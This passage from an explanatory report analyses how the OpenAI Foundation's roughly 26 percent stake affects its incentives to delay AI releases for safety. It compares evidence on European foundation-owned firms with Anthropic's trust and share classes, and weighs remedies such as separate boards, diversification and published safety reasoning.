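The old structure was better in this respect, though by less than critics sometimes imply. The nonprofit had a 2 percent claim on near-term profits, so a delay that cost OpenAI $10 billion of profit would have cost the nonprofit about $200 million, a loss it could almost ignore. A 26 percent shareholder would lose $2.6 billion. But the nonprofit's claim on distant profits still gave it a financial reason to want OpenAI to succeed eventually.

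A large stake also gives the Foundation a reason to watch the company closely. If better oversight prevented a mistake that would have cost the Group 1 percent of its $852 billion value, the Foundation would save about $2 billion. An oversight team with a budget of $50 million a year could pay for itself many times over. This is a good reason to hire such a team, but there is no public evidence that the Foundation has done so. A team that looked only for threats to the share price would also miss dangers that mainly affect people other than shareholders.

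### Could the Foundation profit from weakening its own control?

The stake creates the greatest conflict of interest when the Foundation considers loosening its control of OpenAI. If investors would pay 5 percent more for OpenAI's shares once the Foundation gave up some of its powers, the Group's value would rise by $62.5 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI has been seeking. The Foundation would gain almost $14 billion, and Microsoft slightly more.

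One critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company go back to the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement. The rule against considering money might not apply to a change in voting rights, since directors could describe it as a matter of corporate governance rather than safety.

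The Foundation would have to notify California's attorney general before making such a change. Investors may not demand one anyway. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public in the United States since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This suggests that investors will buy shares with little voting power if they expect the company to do well. They might be less comfortable with control by a charity, though, because founders who wanted a high share price probably controlled most of the companies with multiple share classes.

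### Would a stake of 5 or 60 percent be better?

We can separate the effect of the stake from the effect of control by comparing three hypothetical versions of the Foundation with the same votes and the same power to appoint directors. They own 5, 26 and 60 percent of the Group and have no other assets. As in the earlier worked example, a safety delay reduces the Group's $852 billion value by 5 percent, or $42.6 billion.

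| Foundation's stake | Value before the delay | Loss from the delay | Loss as a share of its wealth | Loss to other shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | 5% | $40.5 billion |
| 26% | $221.5 billion | $11.1 billion | 5% | $31.5 billion |
| 60% | $511.2 billion | $25.6 billion | 5% | $17.0 billion |

The larger the Foundation's stake, the more money it loses by being cautious. If the delay were worth $5 billion to the mission, a Foundation with a 5 percent stake should accept it even after counting its own loss, but one with 26 or 60 percent would have a financial reason to refuse.

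The stake matters much less when the danger is very large. If the delay reduced the chance of a worldwide catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, even the Foundation with 60 percent should accept it as long as preventing the catastrophe was worth more than $25.6 trillion. That is less than a quarter of the world's annual economic output, so all three versions should make the same choice. A smaller stake would mainly help with moderate risks, where the benefit of waiting is closer to its cost.

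A smaller stake would not make the Foundation less dependent on OpenAI. Because it owns nothing else, a fall in OpenAI's share price would reduce its wealth by the same fraction whatever the size of its stake. A small stake could make it more anxious about the price. If the price halved, a 5 percent stake would be worth about $21 billion, too little to cover the Foundation's $25 billion commitment, while a 26 percent stake would still be worth about $111 billion.

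A 60 percent stake would make the Foundation bear most of the cost of its decisions, so other investors would have less reason to complain about them. It would also give the Foundation more reason to prevent business mistakes. But every delay would cost the Foundation more, and it would become more like an ordinary owner that also has a charitable purpose.

If the Foundation keeps its 26 percent, a delay costs it $11.1 billion whether Microsoft holds 5, 27 or 60 percent. Having nearly equal stakes therefore adds nothing to the Foundation's own incentive to avoid a delay. Microsoft's large stake even helps the Foundation a little, because it gives Microsoft less reason to overcharge OpenAI for computing.

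Holding similar stakes may still somewhat influence how people think. The same bankers can advise both holders on OpenAI's share price, and directors may start to compare the Foundation's returns with Microsoft's. But the Foundation would face almost the same pressure with a 15 percent stake.

### What can other foundation-owned companies teach us?

European charities have controlled large companies for generations, sometimes with a much smaller share of the capital than of the votes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, has a minority of the drugmaker's capital but a majority of its votes. By 2024 Novo Nordisk was Europe's second most valuable company, which shows that investors will put a lot of money into a company they cannot control.

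Schröder and Thomsen tested whether such companies generally do worse than others. They searched annual reports, websites and company databases and found 237 listed companies with a foundation as controlling shareholder. They kept those in which a foundation was the largest owner and had at least 20 percent of the votes, and excluded banks, utilities and foundations linked to governments. They paired each company with a family-owned or investor-owned one of similar size in the same industry. The final sample covered 296 companies from 2001 to 2020, 97 of them foundation-owned.

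The foundation-owned companies did at least as well as the others:

- Their average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation were 12.1 percent of their assets, compared with 10 percent for the others. After adjusting for differences such as size, debt and growth, the gap was 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points.
- Investors valued them more highly. Their average Tobin's q, which compares the market value of a company's shares plus its debt with the book value of its assets, was 1.63, compared with 1.32.
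- They recovered better from the 2008 financial crisis and seem to have cut fewer jobs, though the result for jobs was statistically weak.
- Their share prices rose slightly more when they announced acquisitions.

These results do not prove that foundation ownership causes success, because founders may be more likely to give a company to a foundation when it is already strong. The foundations in the sample had kept their stakes for an average of 44 years, and the advantage was clearest among the older ones. For foundations that had taken over within the past 45 years, the difference in profitability was not statistically significant. The OpenAI Foundation has had its present stake for just over a year. Several foundations that own companies, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, helped pay for the research.

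In a separate analysis, Schröder and Thomsen found that performance fell as a foundation's share of the company rose to about 20 to 25 percent, then improved above that level. Profitability seemed highest at around 50 percent. The OpenAI Foundation's stake, now between 22 and 24 percent, is near the low point. That is a reason for some concern about efficiency, but the analysis did not measure whether foundations with such stakes guarded a mission less well.

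Listing OpenAI on the stock market could matter more. Among comparable foundation-owned companies, the listed ones earned a return on assets 3.4 percentage points lower than the private ones and invested much less. Schröder and Thomsen suggest that pressure from outside shareholders may explain this. If they are right, a listing could make it harder for the Foundation to accept a costly delay, even though its votes stay the same.

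Good financial results are a poor measure of how well a foundation guards a mission. They could mean that foundations run companies patiently, or that foundations rarely make companies give up profit. Better evidence would be a count of the times a foundation made a company forgo money for its purpose, with a record of what happened afterward. The closest available evidence is weaker. Schröder and Thomsen found in other work that foundation-owned companies had better environmental and social records. In this study, such companies were also more likely to publish a purpose beyond profit, but publishing one takes little effort.

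Other research by Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies borrow less, survive longer and replace their managers less often. Such patience would suit a company developing a dangerous technology. But low turnover could also mean that foundations are slow to dismiss bad managers, and OpenAI has already made its chief executive harder to dismiss.

The comparison with Novo Nordisk has limits too. A drugmaker needs approval from medicines regulators before it can sell a new drug, so its foundation is not the main safeguard against a dangerous product. Novo Nordisk also pays dividends, so its foundation does not need to sell shares. And selling an effective medicine usually serves a charitable interest in health, whereas releasing a more capable AI model may or may not serve the OpenAI Foundation's mission. Novo Nordisk is therefore good evidence that a charity can keep control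 for a long time with a minority of the capital, but poor evidence that the OpenAI Foundation would stop a profitable release.

*Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), which reviews evidence from several European countries and the United States, judges foundation ownership favorably but warns that it depends on good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted." Courts and regulators can help, but how strictly they enforce the rules varies between countries, according to IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*.

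### Does Anthropic's trust avoid the problem?

Anthropic gives control of its board to people with no financial stake in the company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees, who own no Anthropic shares and are independent of its managers and investors, according to Anthropic (2026). The trust has one share of a special class, Class T, which lets it elect a majority of the directors but gives it no part of the company's value, so the trust loses no money if Anthropic's share price falls.

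Anthropic published the full share structure in October 2026, before its listing the following month. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares:

- Class A is the ordinary stock that the public can buy, with one vote per share.
- Class T belongs to the trust and elects most of the board.
- Class F is a single share belonging to a company owned by the seven co-founders. It has 50.1 percent of the votes on other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, and no economic value.
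- Class E belongs to employees, who can vote on a few limited matters.
- Class N has the same economic rights as Class A but almost no votes. Its holders are mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google.

Class N would be an interesting model for Microsoft's stake because it lets a strategic investor share in the company's success without voting on who runs it. It would change little in practice for OpenAI, since Microsoft already has no say in appointing directors.

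Anthropic has also separated charitable money from control. Lichtenberg reports that it put about 5 percent of the company into a Public Benefit Fund. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected when Anthropic filed, those shares would be worth about $75 billion. Because the fund is separate from the trustees who choose most of the directors, those trustees do not need a high share price to pay for grants.

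The co-founders do have a lot of money at stake. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, which, given the size of the Public Benefit Fund, is roughly 1.4 percent of the company, or 10 percent for all seven. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, which weakens the personal incentive but could leave them, like the Foundation, hoping for a high share price to fund good works.

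Their voting power also limits the trust. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it resembles a good governance body more than an AI safety body. Before the listing, Fortune reported that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement. The power to override the trust seems to have moved from outside investors to people inside the company.

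| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Economic stake | About 24% in June 2026 | None |
| Power over the board | Appoints every director | Elects a majority, four of seven |
| Overlap with the company | Nine of eleven directors sit on both boards | Trustees are independent of management |
| Stopping a model | Its own committee can halt a release | Apparently only through the directors it elects |
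| Who could override it | Nobody can take away its Class N shares without its consent | Founders and employees together |
| Public supervision | Two attorneys general, under published commitments | No comparable agreement known |

The right to appoint a majority of the board gives less control if its holder doesn't fully use it. In early October 2026, one of the four board seats that Anthropic's trust fills had been empty since May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The trust had therefore chosen only three of the six serving directors, and the chief executive could break a tie. The agreement that governs the trust was still secret at the time. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) also describes the trust as opaque, but reports that it can stop some company decisions.

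The trust's control of the board also exempts Anthropic from some stock exchange rules. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominations and governance committee, which would otherwise have to be independent. A guardian with no money at stake can therefore still leave insiders with considerable power.

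The trust's lack of a financial interest hasn't made Anthropic willing to slow down by itself either. Mowshowitz reads the filing as showing that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but wants any broader slowdown to cover the whole industry. Competition and the founders' views may matter more than whether the controlling body owns shares. The article *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the listing terms appeared, argues that after OpenAI's experience, it is dangerous to assume that real power in an AI company matches the documents.

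### Which remedies would help?

Four changes could make the Foundation a better guardian, but each addresses a different weakness.

#### Separate boards

Separate boards would stop the same people from supervising themselves. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the Group's board. For directors from outside the Group to hold a majority at the Foundation, four of those nine would have to leave one of the two boards, and outsiders would have to fill any Foundation seats left vacant. Alternatively, the Foundation could keep all its current directors and add eight outsiders, which would make a board of nineteen.

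Research on Danish foundations offers some support for this idea. Hansmann and Thomsen (2013), in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, found that companies performed better when the foundation was more separate from the company's managers. They thought distance helped managers concentrate on profit. At OpenAI, that focus could make the Group more commercial, so separation would improve safety only if the Foundation's directors were willing and able to push back.

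Separate directors would also need good information, since outsiders may know less about unreleased models. Letting them attend Group board meetings without a vote, as two Foundation directors already do, is a reasonable solution. They would still want money for grants, however, so appointing them would not remove the financial interest.

#### Independent advisers

Outside experts could check the Group's safety tests and help the committee ask better questions. A budget of $50 million a year would be about 0.03 percent of the $167 billion in the Foundation's tax filing. The Foundation should pay these experts in cash, not OpenAI shares, and avoid hiring people who hope to work for the Group.

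Advisers can help only if they see the evidence before a release date becomes hard to change. The Foundation could use its right of access to the Group's staff and models to demand that evidence in time. The committee could still ignore the advisers, but that would be harder to justify if something later went wrong.

#### Diversification

The Foundation could reduce its financial conflict most directly by selling OpenAI shares and buying other investments. If it moved half its wealth into investments unrelated to AI, a 5 percent fall in the Group's value would cost the Foundation 2.5 percent of its wealth instead of 5 percent. A stock market fund would protect it less, because such funds hold shares in many companies that benefit from AI, including Microsoft.

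The Foundation has to keep some of the proceeds for this to work. If it sells shares and immediately gives all the money away, it will have a smaller stake but still own almost nothing else. A delay would then cost it less money but just as large a share of its wealth.

Diversification would also be slow. Selling 11 percentage points at 1 percent of the Group per quarter would take almost three years after any lock-up ends. During that time the Foundation might care more about the share price over the next few quarters, which could be worse than having a long-term stake. Fixing the sales schedule in advance would help, because directors could not delay a sale until after a popular release. The warrant would still be a separate incentive to take risks.

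A more thorough version would put the ordinary shares in a separate charity and leave the Class N shares with the Foundation. One group of directors would manage the money and another would supervise OpenAI, much as Anthropic separates its fund from its trust. The Foundation would need a guaranteed budget, or it would soon depend on the company again. The change would also raise difficult tax questions, and the attorneys general would need to review it carefully.

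#### Published reasons for safety decisions

The easiest remedy would be for the committee to publish the reasons for its decisions, which it could begin immediately. After each major release, it could disclose what evidence it saw, whether it asked for a delay, which directors withdrew because of a conflict of interest, and why it considered the remaining risks acceptable. It could leave out details that would help attackers and publish some material later.

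This would help the attorneys general check whether the committee follows the rule that only the mission counts, and it would let outsiders see whether the committee is more lenient with profitable models than with unimportant ones. The main danger is that lawyers would reduce every explanation to the same few safe sentences. Requiring the committee to report dissenting votes and the length of any delay would make that harder.

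Publishing the committee's reasons would work with the current board and stake, while separate boards and diversification could take years to arrange. It would not make the Foundation care less about money, however. If the committee refused to explain even an ordinary release, the attorneys general would have good reason to insist on the harder changes.
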